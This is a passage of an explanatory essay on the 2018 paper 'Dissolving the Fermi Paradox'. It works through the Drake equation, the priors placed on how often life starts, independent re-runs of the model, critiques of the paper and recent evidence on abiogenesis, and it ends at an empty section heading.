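# "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018) by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord

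## What is the Fermi paradox, and how can a best guess create it?

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between a confident expectation that the galaxy holds many alien civilizations and the absence of any sign of them. The expectation arises because the Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, planets are common around them, and the physics and chemistry that permitted life on Earth hold everywhere. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, puts the average age of the galaxy's rocky planets at about 7 billion years, which would give a typical civilization a head start of some 2.5 billion years on humanity. Yet nobody has found a signal, a trace of engineering around another star or a relic of a visit. Few scientists dispute this absence of evidence, called the Fermi observation, but the expectation is easier to challenge.

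In June 2018 Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, challenged the Fermi paradox in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, a preprint posted on arXiv. They make three claims. First, an empty galaxy was never improbable, given how little anyone knows about the origin of life; their model puts the chance at 52% before considering any observations of the sky. Second, the failure to find signs of other civilizations makes an empty galaxy even more probable. Third, that failure is no reason for pessimism about human survival. The paper has been widely read, but apparently no journal has published it. Oxford's repository records it as neither published nor peer reviewed, the UK's 2021 research assessment lists it as a working paper in philosophy, and Ord's *Research* page still listed only the preprint in May 2026.

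### Fermi's question

The name "Fermi paradox" goes back to a lunch at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, in the summer of 1950. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) collects letters from the three surviving people who had eaten with the physicist Enrico Fermi that day. On the walk to lunch, they had talked about flying saucers and a New Yorker cartoon of little green men stealing the city's trash cans. Later, during a conversation about something else, Fermi asked where everybody was, and the others laughed because they all knew at once that he meant extraterrestrials.

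Their memories differ on what came next. Edward Teller thought little followed. Herbert York remembered Fermi making a series of estimates (the probability of earthlike planets, of life on such a planet, of humans once life exists, and the likely duration of high technology) and concluding that aliens ought to have visited Earth long ago and many times. York also recalled, less clearly, some reasons why they had not: interstellar flight might be impossible or not worth the effort, or civilizations might not last long enough.

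Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*, objects that Fermi never published on the subject and seems to have doubted interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens. It was the astronomer Michael Hart who argued, in 1975, that aliens do not exist because a spacefaring civilization could fill the galaxy in a few million years and none has reached Earth. In Scientific American's *The Fermi Paradox Is Not Fermi's, and It Is Not a Paradox*, Gray traces the phrase "Fermi paradox" to a 1977 paper by David Stephenson, and complains that attaching Fermi's name to the argument helped end NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). A reply, *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem* (2016), counters that the puzzle remains central to SETI whatever it is called. Gray seems right about the label. But if York's memory is sound, Fermi did perform the multiplication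 that produces the expectation of aliens, and the 2018 paper is about that multiplication.

### From stars to civilizations

The standard form of the multiplication is the Drake equation. The radio astronomer Frank Drake wrote it down in 1961 as an agenda for a small meeting at Green Bank, West Virginia, by listing what one would need to know to predict how many civilizations a radio search might detect:

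N = R\* × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

| Factor | Meaning | Guesses in 1961 |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | stars that form in the galaxy per year | 1 |
| f_p | fraction of stars that have planets | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| n_e | habitable planets per star with planets | 1 to 5 |
| f_l | fraction of habitable planets on which life arises | 1 |
| f_i | fraction of planets with life on which intelligence arises | 1 |
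| f_c | fraction of intelligent species that become detectable | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| L | years for which a civilization stays detectable | 1,000 to 100 million |

The lowest guesses multiply to 20 civilizations and the highest to 50 million. The participants gave no range for the two biological factors, f_l and f_i, and assumed that every habitable planet would produce life and then intelligence.

Anyone who accepts a large N has to explain the silence, and writers have proposed dozens of explanations. Perhaps civilizations hide from us and keep Earth as a nature reserve (the "zoo hypothesis"), or perhaps they all destroy themselves. But such explanations have to work almost without exception. Suppose the galaxy holds 1,000 civilizations and each independently has a 99% chance of staying invisible. The chance that all 1,000 stay invisible is 0.99 to the power 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000.

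The paradox is harder to explain when past civilizations are counted. Crawford points out that if the first six factors multiply to one, a new civilization appears every year, and some ten billion have come and gone over the galaxy's history. If each lasted only 1,000 years, the nearest living one would probably be thousands of light-years away, so the lack of radio signals would be no great surprise. But none of the ten billion can have taken over the Earth, because humans would not be here if one had. Crawford sees no reason why many independent civilizations would all follow the same rule about leaving Earth alone, and calls the assumption that they would the "monocultural fallacy", a term from an earlier paper. Universal self-destruction has the same problem, because every species, whatever its biology or politics, would have to destroy itself before it became conspicuous. Without refuting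 these explanations, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that none is needed, because confidence in a large N was never justified.

### What N measures

*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) emphasises that N is an average, not a headcount. It is the number of detectable civilizations to expect for a given set of factor values, so it need not be a whole number. An N of 0.01 means that a hundred galaxies like this one would contain about one detectable civilization in total.

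If each of K stars has the same small chance p of hosting a detectable civilization now, then N = pK. The chance that none of them hosts one is (1 − p)^K, which for small p is almost exactly e^(−N). The chance of an empty galaxy is therefore 0.7% at N = 5, 37% at N = 1, and 99% at N = 0.01.

Glade, Ballet and Bastien (2011) derive the same formula more carefully in *A Stochastic Process Approach of the Drake Equation Parameters*. They assume that civilizations appear at random moments at a steady rate and last for varying lengths of time. They then prove that the number alive settles into a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent random events, with a mean equal to Drake's product. *A Stationary Drake Equation Distribution as a Balance of Birth-Death Processes* (2021) also derives this formula. Both derivations assume that civilizations arise independently.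 Glade and colleagues acknowledge that contact with one long-lived community might prolong the lives of others, in which case civilizations would cluster and the formula would be inaccurate.

### The toy example

A point estimate is a single best-guess number used in place of a range of possible values. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord use a made-up case to show how one can create a paradox. In their example, nine independent probabilities determine whether a star hosts a civilization, and the best guess for each is 0.1. Their product is a one-in-a-billion chance per star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilizations, N, is 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is e^(−100), or 3.7 × 10^(−44). Someone who believed this estimate and then saw an empty sky could reasonably call it a paradox.

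But the 0.1 was only a guess. Suppose instead that each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Its average is still 0.1, and the average of N is still 100, but there is now a 21.45% chance that the galaxy is empty.

The reason is that the average of e^(−N) over an uncertain N can be far larger than e^(−N) at the average N. Scott Alexander, in *SSC Journal Club* (2018), gives an extreme case. God flips a coin and makes ten billion civilizations on heads and none on tails. The average is five billion, which makes an empty universe look impossible, but it happens half the time.

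In the toy example, a few low draws together have an effect similar to a tail of extreme values. If three of the nine factors turn out to be 0.02 instead of 0.1, N drops from 100 to 0.8, and the galaxy has a 45% chance of being empty. High draws can't offset this, because no factor can exceed double its best guess, and because raising the expected number of civilizations from 100 to 10,000 barely changes the chance of an empty galaxy, which is already practically zero. The median N is only about 9, but a minority of draws with very high N raises the average to 100.

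This can be checked by hand. Write each factor as 0.2 × U, with U spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then

N = 10^11 × 0.2^9 × (U₁ × U₂ × … × U₉) = 51,200 × (U₁ × U₂ × … × U₉)

N falls below 1 when the product of the nine U's is smaller than 1/51,200. In logarithms, that happens when the sum of the nine values of −ln(U) exceeds ln(51,200) = 10.84. Each −ln(U) follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the sum follows a gamma distribution with mean 9 and standard deviation 3. The threshold is only 0.6 standard deviations above the mean, which is nothing remarkable, and the exact probability of exceeding it is

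e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2! + … + x⁸/8!), with x = 10.84

or 24.6%.

An independent simulation with about ten million draws gave a 24.63% chance that N is below 1 and a 21.43% chance that the galaxy is empty, which is very close to the paper's figure. The two percentages differ because N is an expected number, so a galaxy with N below 1 can still be inhabited. At N = 0.5, somebody is there 39% of the time. Galaxies with N above 1 can also be empty, as happens 14% of the time at N = 2, but this has a smaller effect here. The difference matters because the paper's main results use "alone in the galaxy" as shorthand for N below 1.

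Replacing guesses with ranges makes an empty galaxy likely only if the ranges reach low enough. If each of the nine factors ranges from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 0.2, the average N rises to 195 million, and N falls below 1 only about 6 times in 100,000. Whether the real ranges reach low enough is a question for chemistry and biology.

### What was new in 2018

Sturrock (1980), in *Uncertainty in Estimates of the Number of Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, had already proposed replacing the estimate of every factor in the Drake equation with a distribution, though the 2018 paper does not cite this work. Sturrock also explained how averages mislead. Carl Sagan had given civilizations a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and a 99% chance of lasting a hundred, and had put the mean, about ten million years, into the equation. Sturrock wrote that the mean is fine for finding the average N, but that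 anyone who wants the probability of a very small N should keep the two cases separate.

Sturrock then combined four published sets of guesses and got a 95% range for N from 100 to 10 billion. He thought even this range was too narrow, because the guessers had relied on the same data and had probably read each other's work.

The 2018 paper cites three later efforts. Forgan (2008), in *A Numerical Testbed for Hypotheses of Extraterrestrial Life and Intelligence*, complained that the field relied on average values, and instead used Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values many times to see how the results spread. Glade and colleagues recount that in 2010 Claudio Maccone attached a random variable to each factor and applied the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve. Because the equation is a product, the bell curve applies to the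 logarithm of N. Glade and colleagues added their own error estimate, but it covers only the random variation that remains once the factors are fixed. For an N of 10, this error is about 3 either way, and Sturrock had already remarked that for an N of a million it is only 0.1%. The estimate leaves out uncertainty about the factors themselves, which is much larger.

The physicist Max Tegmark came closest to the paper's conclusion in the 2014 book *Our Mathematical Universe*. Tegmark assumed that the typical distance between neighbouring civilizations was equally likely to fall at any order of magnitude (factor of ten). The silence suggests that this distance exceeds the size of the galaxy, about 10^21 metres. The edge of the observable universe is only six orders of magnitude further out, and the distance could be larger still, without limit, so our nearest neighbours are probably too far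 away for us ever to see. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord accept the outline of this argument but not its very abstract prior (the degree of belief held before seeing the evidence). They build their own prior from published estimates and from what scientists know about each factor.

In his FAQ on the paper, Sandberg responds to the complaint that everybody already knew this by saying that people rarely make this common knowledge explicit, and that a fair number of papers still state minimum probabilities for life with far more confidence than the science supports. Sturrock, for example, put f_l at about 0.6, uncertain by a factor of two either way, and his guesses give only about a 0.1% chance that N is below 1. By contrast, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord let the rate at which life starts vary over more than a hundred orders of magnitude.

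## How likely was it that we are alone, before looking at the sky?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate the chance that N is below 1 in two ways. They get 30% using only numbers that other researchers had published, and 52% using their own reading of the science, including that vast range for the origin of life. Both figures are judgments about how strongly a well-informed person should have expected an empty galaxy, not measurements.

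### Reshuffling the published guesses

Published values of N span 11 orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord collected the values used for each factor in those calculations. Their simulation draws one published value of each factor at random, so the values of f_l and f_i often come from different authors, and multiplies them all. It repeats this process many times.

The recombined N has a median of 100 and a mean of 53 million, but 30% of draws (interval 27% to 52%) give an N below 1, and 10% (interval 0.2% to 20%) give an N below 10^(−10). An N of 10^(−10) means about one civilization in ten billion galaxies like ours, and "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses it as the cut-off for being alone in the observable universe.

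The reshuffling is meant to break up habits. According to Sandberg's FAQ, authors tend to fall into two schools, one expecting N to be about 1 and the other expecting it to be about as large as L, the lifetime of a civilization in years. Someone who expects a certain answer can reach it by nudging a few factors without noticing. Williams (2018), in *New model predicts that we're probably the only advanced civilization*, quotes Sandberg as calling the equation "very sensitive to bias" for this reason. Small changes compound, so doubling all seven guesses multiplies N by 128.

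One objection is that recombining bad guesses only produces more bad guesses. Sandberg agrees that the published estimates are overconfident, and probably too optimistic as well, because sceptics write fewer papers about aliens. He thinks this makes the result conservative, since if even these estimates leave a large chance of an empty galaxy, less confident and less optimistic ones would too.

That seems right for the galaxy, but the 10% figure for the observable universe is much less reliable. Sandberg reports that five published values of f_l lie between 10^(−30) and 10^(−5), while all the others lie between 10^(−3) and 1. One value of f_i is microscopic, and nearly all the rest are above one in a thousand. N is very unlikely to be as low as 10^(−10) unless one of these few low values is drawn, so a handful of pessimistic estimates must account for most of the 10%. This probably explains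 why the interval is so wide.

### A range for every factor

For their main estimate, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord replace the published guesses with ranges of their own. They give six of the seven factors a log-uniform distribution, which makes every order of magnitude within the range equally likely. A civilization's detectable lifetime, for example, is as likely to be between 100 and 1,000 years as between 1 billion and 10 billion.

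| Factor | Distribution | Average of the base-10 logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| R\* | log-uniform, 1 to 100 stars per year | 1 |
| f_p | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| n_e | log-uniform, 0.1 to 1 | −0.5 |
| f_l | 1 − e^(−λVt), where λVt is log-normal with median 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude | 0 (for λVt) |
| f_i | log-uniform, 0.001 to 1 | −1.5 |
| f_c | log-uniform, 0.01 to 1 | −1 |
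| L | log-uniform, 100 to 10 billion years | 6 |

Sandberg calls the table "to some degree a caricature of current knowledge", and some of its ranges are wider than necessary. The FAQ puts the real uncertainty in the star formation rate at less than one order of magnitude, but the table allows two. Other ranges could be wider. "Rare Earth" arguments, on which planets like ours need a long list of lucky circumstances, would push n_e below 10^(−12). Sandberg, Drexler and Ord left them out after checking that including them changed little. L stops at 10 billion years because the Drake equation assumes a steady state, in which civilizations disappear as fast as they arise. If civilizations lasted longer than that, their number would still be growing.

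The most surprising range is the one for f_i, which spans only three orders of magnitude. Sandberg thinks the true uncertainty about intelligence could also be about a hundred orders of magnitude, and he shows that the estimate depends on what one counts. Earth has had perhaps 5 billion species and one of them became technological, which suggests odds of one in 5 billion. But if the right unit is a whole assemblage of 10 million species living together, the odds are one in 500. The model uses the narrow range because a wider one would have made the graphs hard to read, and a supplement covers the wider case. The headline figures therefore rest on a favourable assumption about how often intelligence evolves, and all of the extreme uncertainty in them comes from f_l.

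### How often does life start?

Nobody can observe f_l directly, so Sandberg, Drexler and Ord derive it from the rate of abiogenesis, λ, which is the number of times life starts per cubic metre of suitable material per year. If a planet has a volume V of such material and conditions stay suitable for t years, the expected number of times life starts there is λ × V × t.

By the same reasoning that gave e^(−N) for an empty galaxy, the chance that life never starts there is e^(−λVt). It therefore starts at least once with probability

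f_l = 1 − e^(−λVt)

Life arises on about 1% of habitable planets if λVt is 0.01, 63% if it is 1, and more than 99% if it is 5. Above 5, a faster rate barely raises f_l, which can't exceed 1. Below about 0.1, f_l is practically equal to λVt and can get arbitrarily close to 0.

The formula follows Spiegel and Turner's *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth* (2011), which used a rate per planet and did not separate out the volume. Spiegel and Turner acknowledged that the formula is crude. It treats the origin of life as a single instantaneous event, occurring at a constant rate by one mechanism in one kind of environment, although a long chain of events over a long period is far more plausible. They argued that too little is known about the real process to justify a more elaborate model.

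Sandberg's FAQ says t is uncertain by at least three orders of magnitude, from 10 million to 10 billion years. V is uncertain by more than twenty, because the suitable material might be an entire ocean or only the pockets of brine in floating ice. Water tends to break up the long chains that make up proteins and nucleic acids, so many researchers look for the origin of life in places that are repeatedly wet and dry, which are much smaller than an ocean. The uncertainty in λ is over a hundred orders of magnitude, and this figure has to rest on an argument because nobody has measured anything of the kind.

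The argument starts with a comparison to protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that works only when folded into the right shape. In 1969 the biologist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that even a short chain has so many possible shapes that trying them at random would take longer than the age of the universe. Real proteins fold quickly because evolution has favoured chains that are guided towards the right shape. Before life began, there was no evolution to provide this guidance. If the first self-copying molecule had to form by chance, its parts may have had to fall into a fairly long and specific order, which could also take longer than the age of the universe.

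With four kinds of building block, there are about 10^60 possible sequences of length 100 and about 10^120 of length 200. If only one sequence worked, not knowing whether the first replicator needed 100 units or 200 would already mean an uncertainty of sixty orders of magnitude. Presumably many sequences would work, and perhaps much shorter ones would do, in which case life could start easily. The argument is that we can't tell these cases apart with current chemistry.

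Sandberg, Drexler and Ord add a second hurdle, the step from RNA-based life to life that makes proteins. Many biologists think that early organisms used RNA both to store genetic information and to run their chemistry, and that the machinery for building proteins from genetic instructions came later. All known organisms share nearly the same genetic system, which, by Sandberg's estimate, has changed only rarely and slightly in about 10^40 cell divisions. If the older system was equally rigid, a major upgrade might happen less than once in 10^100 cell divisions, but it may instead have been very easy to upgrade.

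Life could also get stuck with a genetic system that is good enough to spread but closes off the route to better ones. *SSC Journal Club* highlights a passage about this in the paper's supplement. Evolution might then stop, or proceed so slowly that complex organisms have not yet had time to appear. In the FAQ, Sandberg says that if inflexible genetic systems arise a trillion times as often as flexible ones, only about one living planet in a trillion has the flexible kind. Life could then be common in the universe even if intelligent life is extremely rare. This argument concerns f_i, but the headline model hardly uses it there.

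### The choice that matters most

These arguments make a wide range for λVt plausible, but they don't determine a particular distribution. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord chose a log-normal with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The logarithm of λVt therefore follows a bell curve centred on zero, and there is about a two-thirds chance that λVt lies between 10^(−50) and 10^50.

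Taken literally, the upper half of this curve includes worlds where life appears within minutes in any puddle of primordial soup, which Sandberg doubts anybody believes. These extreme values don't distort the result, because f_l is practically 1 whether λVt is a thousand or 10^50. The upper half of the curve just means that life starts on nearly every suitable planet.

The lower half spreads out over ever smaller values of f_l. By the formula above, there is only about a 2% chance that f_l lies between 1% and 99%. Lonnie Chrisman and colleagues at Lumina, a company that makes modelling software, noticed this when they rebuilt the model. In their article *Where Is Everybody?*, they describe two spikes, one near 0 and one near 1, and consider it a flaw that a supposedly continuous range behaves almost like a coin toss.

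With these distributions, the mean of N is 27 million and the median is 0.32. The probability that N is below 1 is 52%, and the probability that it is below 10^(−10) is 38%. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord set every factor except f_l to its most optimistic value, these probabilities fell only to 41% and 32%. Those six values are very generous, since they multiply to 10^12, which would give the galaxy more civilizations than stars if life always started.

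### Checking the result by hand

The following check does not appear in the paper, but it needs only the table of factors and the normal distribution. Leaving out f_l, the average logarithms in that table sum to

1 − 0.5 − 0.5 − 1.5 − 1 + 6 = 3.5

If life started on every suitable planet, a typical N would be about 10^3.5, or roughly 3,000. N therefore falls below 10^(−10) when λVt is below about 10^(−13.5). With a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, that is only 13.5/50 = 0.27 standard deviations below the median. About 39% of a bell curve's area lies below that point, close to the paper's figure of 38%.

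For us to be alone in the galaxy, λVt has to be below about 10^(−3.5), which is just 0.07 standard deviations under the median and has a probability of about 47%. The other factors add 5 percentage points, for a total of 52%. Their product is less than 1 in about a tenth of draws, mostly because civilizations are short-lived, and life is common in half of those draws.

Without f_l, the mean of N would be about 55 million. Because f_l is usually close to either 0 or 1, with roughly equal probability, including it halves the mean to about 28 million.

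The same method shows what happens when only the spread of λVt changes and everything else stays as it is:

| Standard deviation of λVt, in orders of magnitude | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10^(−10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 52% | 39% |
| 21.7 | 48% | 27% |
| 10 | 41% | 10% |
| 5 | 31% | 1% |

Even with a much narrower spread, it remains quite likely that we are alone in the galaxy, but not that we are alone in the observable universe. With a spread of 5 orders of magnitude, the probability that we are alone in the observable universe is almost zero. Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, likewise trace most of the model's long tail of tiny values to how f_l is modelled.

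When Baak and Snoek reran the model, they got 48% for the galaxy and only 26% for the observable universe. Chrisman and colleagues also got 48%, and could not work out why their results differed from the paper's even after reading its code. Their version applies the standard deviation of 50 to natural logarithms, and 50 natural-log units are only 21.7 orders of magnitude, the figure shown in the table. Baak and Snoek's figures are consistent with the same choice. If they did the same, both teams unintentionally tested a model with less than half the stated spread, and the result for the galaxy barely changed, while the result for the universe fell by about a third.

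Sandberg says of the model that "it is the vast ranges of uncertainty that are doing the heavy lifting". They are, but the median also matters. With the median of λVt at 1, life is common in half of all draws, so widening the distribution can never push the chance of an empty universe above 50%. Chrisman and colleagues also tried a version, which they attribute to the paper, that draws t, V and λ from separate log-uniform ranges, with λ running from 10^(−188) to 10^15. The middle of the resulting range for λVt is near 10^(−70), and the chance that N is below 1 rises to 84%.

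## Is our ignorance about the origin of life really that wide?

James Fodor, who wrote a critique of the paper in 2020, also rebuilt the model. He got 47% for the galaxy and 26% for the observable universe. Both figures are close to Baak and Snoek's, and the galaxy figure is also close to the one Chrisman and colleagues got. Baak and Snoek call the original's tail of tiny values "remarkably flat". That flatness would explain why these results differ from the paper's, but Baak and Snoek don't say what causes it.

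The likely reason is the mix-up of units described above, which shrinks the spread from 50 orders of magnitude to 21.7. Two other published results fit this explanation. Chrisman and colleagues report that the middle half of their values for λVt runs from 2 × 10^(−15) to 4 × 10^14. The middle half of a bell curve lies within 0.674 standard deviations of its centre. If the standard deviation is 50 natural-log units, that is a factor of about 4 × 10^14 either way, which matches the reported range. If it were 50 orders of magnitude, the range would run from about 10^(−34) to 10^34.

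Fodor also reran the version in which every factor except f_l takes its most optimistic value, and got a 28% probability that we are alone in the galaxy and a 15% probability that we are alone in the universe, compared with 41% and 32% in the paper. The other factors multiply to 10^12, so we are alone in the galaxy if λVt is below 10^(−12) and alone in the universe if it is below 10^(−22). A spread of 21.7 orders of magnitude in λVt gives probabilities of 29% and 16%, and a spread of 50 gives 41% and 33%. The teams therefore seem to have done the same calculation but assumed different amounts of uncertainty about λVt.

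### Fodor's case for a narrower range

Fodor complains that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord never properly justify the width of their range. In a supplement to the paper, they call a log uncertainty of more than 300 for λ "conservative", but Fodor can't find their reason for choosing 300. He also thinks that protein folding is a poor guide to the origin of life, because early life probably relied on still-unknown catalysts that made the necessary reactions much faster. And he asks why they derive only f_l from a rate. One could also model the emergence of intelligence as a rate per species and per area of land, for example, but they give f_i a simple range.

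The choice has large effects, as these alternatives show:

| Treatment of f_l | Chance that N is below 1 | Chance that N is below 10^(−10) |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's distribution, rerun by Fodor | 47% | 26% |
| Log-uniform over published values, without outliers (Fodor) | 50% | 0.004% |
| Log-uniform from 0.01 to 1, with most other factors more optimistic too (Fodor) | 6% | about 0% |
| A smooth curve with an average of 9% (Chrisman and colleagues) | 23% | not reported |
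| Fixed at 16% (Chrisman and colleagues) | 17% | not reported |
| Fixed at 100% (Chrisman and colleagues) | 10% | not reported |

Fodor's log-uniform version is the most informative of these. Judging by its median and mean, f_l ranges over seven or eight orders of magnitude, which is narrow by the paper's standards. Half the time, N is still below 1, but an empty universe almost never occurs. We therefore don't need a range of a hundred orders of magnitude to argue that the galaxy may be empty, but we do need something close to the paper's assumption to argue that the universe may be.

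Fodor objects more generally that the method is biased towards finding that we are alone. Fractions can't exceed 1 but can be arbitrarily small, so almost any added uncertainty makes an empty galaxy seem more likely. If chemists proposed a new route to life, for example, λ would become more uncertain. That would widen its range and raise the estimated chance that we are alone, even though an extra route can only make it easier for life to start.

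Fodor is right about this example. When someone finds a new route to life, the whole distribution should shift upwards, not widen in both directions. But the lack of a lower limit is not a flaw in the method, because the probability of life on a planet could be 10^(−40), and anyone who wants to exclude this needs evidence.

Fodor also looked up the lowest published values of f_l and f_i that the paper cites. He could check six, and four were wrong. One source gives 10^(−17) as the chance that a particular kind of long molecule forms at random, not as an estimate of f_l. Another figure does not appear in the cited book, whose table gives 10%. A third comes from Frank Tipler's argument that aliens don't exist because none of their probes have arrived, which already uses the silence as evidence and so can't be part of an estimate of what to expect before looking.

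These errors weaken the results of reshuffling published guesses, especially the 10% chance of an empty universe, which depended on a few very low values. They don't affect the 52% and 38% figures, which don't use those values.

### Where the floor comes from

Fodor's preferred floor of 0.01 for f_l rests largely on a 2002 analysis by Charles Lineweaver and Tamara Davis. They concluded from life's early appearance on Earth, with 95% confidence, that life arises on more than 13% of similar planets. But they started from a prior in which every value of f_l between 0 and 1 is equally likely. That prior alone implies only a 0.1% chance that f_l is below 0.001, and a 95% chance that it is above 5%. The fossil evidence only raised that bound from 5% to 13%.

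Brewer (2008), in *The Implications of the Early Formation of Life on Earth*, redid the analysis with a prior that spreads belief evenly over orders of magnitude. Life's early start on Earth was still evidence that life is common, but only weak evidence, and it did not rule out that life has begun just once in the history of the universe. Spiegel and Turner likewise found the early start compatible with an arbitrarily low chance of abiogenesis.

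Fodor admits that he can't defend his preferred values "with great confidence", and claims only that they are as defensible as the paper's. That is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the paradox, because it requires good reason to think that a tiny f_l is very improbable. Showing that nobody has such a reason is enough to remove the paradox.

### Almost always or almost never

Chrisman and colleagues dislike the two spikes in the paper's distribution for f_l and blame them on an implausibly large range of rates, though their own version has less than half the stated spread. Their milder alternatives, in the table above, give a 17% to 23% chance that N is below 1. They agree that the paper's main conclusion survives.

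*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* defends the two extremes with a thought experiment. Someone drops the same unknown compound into many beakers of water that differ slightly. Before trying it, one should expect either nearly all of the samples to dissolve or hardly any. For about half to dissolve, conditions would have to be right at the point where tiny differences between beakers determine whether the compound dissolves. If habitable planets resemble the beakers, life should arise on nearly all of them or hardly any. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a prior that favors both extremes, proportional to 1/(F(1 − F)) for an unknown fraction F.

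This is a good reason to expect two spikes, though real planets probably differ more than beakers do, which would put some weight back in the middle. But it does not determine how much weight each spike should get. Haldane's formula gives an infinite total, so one has to cut it off near 0 and near 1, and the probability of "hardly ever" depends on where those cut-offs are.

Some priors are even wider than the paper's. In *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, Lacki (2016) bases a prior on the fact that nobody knows how many conditions intelligent life requires. Each extra condition multiplies the probability by another fraction, so if we don't know the number of conditions, we don't know the probability's exponent. The prior covers probabilities from 1 down to 10^(−10^122). It gives more weight to our being isolated, but Lacki warns against being confident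 of this.

### What the early start of life can tell us

Fodor argues that we could just as well have found ourselves on a 9-billion-year-old Earth where life had started late, so the early start should count as evidence. But the Sun is slowly brightening, and by one estimate Earth's biosphere will collapse in about 0.9 billion years. If evolution usually takes 3.7 billion years to produce something like us, life had to start at least 2.8 billion years ago for observers to evolve before the collapse. Our existence as observers therefore partly explains the early start, however rare life is.

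Kipping (2025), in *Strong Evidence That Abiogenesis Is a Rapid Process on Earth Analogs*, works out how much evidence remains after allowing for this. The method comes from Kipping's earlier *An Objective Bayesian Analysis of Life's Early Start and Our Late Arrival* (2020), which compares two hypotheses. On one, life would start quickly almost every time if Earth's history ran again. On the other, it would usually take far longer than it did. For the dates that matter here, the odds in favour of a fast start are at least

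T / (2 × t)

where T is the total lifespan of the biosphere, about 5.3 billion years, and t is the time between the first oceans and the earliest evidence of life. Microfossils put t at 0.7 billion years, for odds of 3.8 to 1. Carbon isotopes in an ancient crystal suggest about 0.3 billion years and odds of 8.7 to 1. In 2024, a genetic study dated the last common ancestor of all living things to 4.2 billion years ago. This reduces t to 0.2 billion years and raises the odds to 13 to 1, past the usual threshold of 10 to 1 for "strong" evidence.

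Kipping does not apply these odds to the paper's results, but a short calculation shows their effect. The paper's prior puts about half its weight on slow rates and half on fast ones. Multiplying the odds of fast rates by 13 lowers the chance that we are alone in the observable universe from 38% to about 6%, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to about 16%. More than half of that 16% comes from cases where life is common but detectable civilizations are not. With the microfossil odds of 3.8 to 1, the chances are about 16% for the universe and 28% for the galaxy.

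That is a large revision, but it lowers the whole tail of tiny values by the same factor instead of cutting it off. Whether life starts on one suitable planet in a million or one in 10^50, the few planets where it starts in time for observers to evolve have the same spread of starting dates. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, derive a formula that shows this. Below a certain rate, the timing evidence hardly helps to distinguish rare life from extremely rare life, so they conclude that an early start "does not rule out pessimistic possibilities".

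The odds of 13 to 1 also depend on uncertain assumptions. Kipping warns that the date of the common ancestor may prove wrong. If life began on Mars and travelled here, the odds drop to between 9 and 10.5 to 1. Kipping's model also treats the whole path from first life to intelligence as a single slow step. If there were several rare steps, the earliest would have come quickly on most planets that completed them all. Extending the same reasoning to n rare steps, including the origin of life, gives odds of about T / (n × t), or only 5 to 1 for five steps. A fast start under Earth's conditions also doesn't show how common those conditions are. If they are extremely rare, the uncertainty moves from f_l to n_e, the number of habitable planets.

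### A short RNA that can copy itself, almost

The paper argues for a wide range because the first self-copying molecule may have needed a long and very specific sequence. Laboratory chemistry bears more directly on this argument. Until recently, the RNA molecules that could copy other RNA were about 150 to 300 units long, and none could make even one of its own two strands. In February 2026, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues reported one with only 45 units, called QT45, in *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*. They started from about 10^13 random sequences and selected for copying ability over 18 rounds.

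To copy itself, an RNA molecule first builds its complementary strand, then uses that strand as a template for a new copy. QT45 can do both steps, but in separate reactions that took 72 days in ice at −7 °C and yielded about 0.2% each. For the new copy, the team also had to supply exactly the right building blocks, including one ready-made piece six units long. QT45 had a half-life of about 117 days in a related mixture, so it breaks down much faster than it copies itself. Gianni and colleagues say it will probably have to become faster and more accurate before it can sustain itself.

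They estimate that about one random sequence in 10^16 would fold into a molecule of this type, so a quarter of a milligram of random RNA strands of this length would contain one on average. They also found two unrelated molecules with similar abilities in the same small sample, which suggests that such molecules are more common than previously thought. So a search through 10^60 or 10^120 sequences, the numbers that made the paper's range look natural, may not be necessary.

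The uncertainty is still enormous, because strands that long first have to form naturally. *Exonuclease Ribozyme Encoded in a Circular Genome*, another 2026 paper, suggests that even 40 to 50 units might be too many for a molecule to form spontaneously. In a simple model where a growing strand has a 50% chance of gaining each further unit before it stops growing, about one strand in 10^13 reaches 45 units. Roughly 200 tonnes of RNA would then have to form to produce one molecule like QT45. If the chance is 10%, only one strand in 10^44 gets that far, and the RNA required would weigh about 300,000 times as much as the Sun. Changing this one unknown probability from 50% to 10% thus increases the amount of RNA required by about thirty orders of magnitude.

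A 2026 review, *Brave new RNA world(s)*, argues that QT45 turns a long-standing qualitative argument into one researchers can test, though such systems may remain far from open-ended evolution. QT45 weakens the case for the lowest values of λ but does not set a lower bound. The other hurdle in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, the step from RNA-based life to life that makes proteins, is as uncertain as before.

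### Is "dissolving" the right word?

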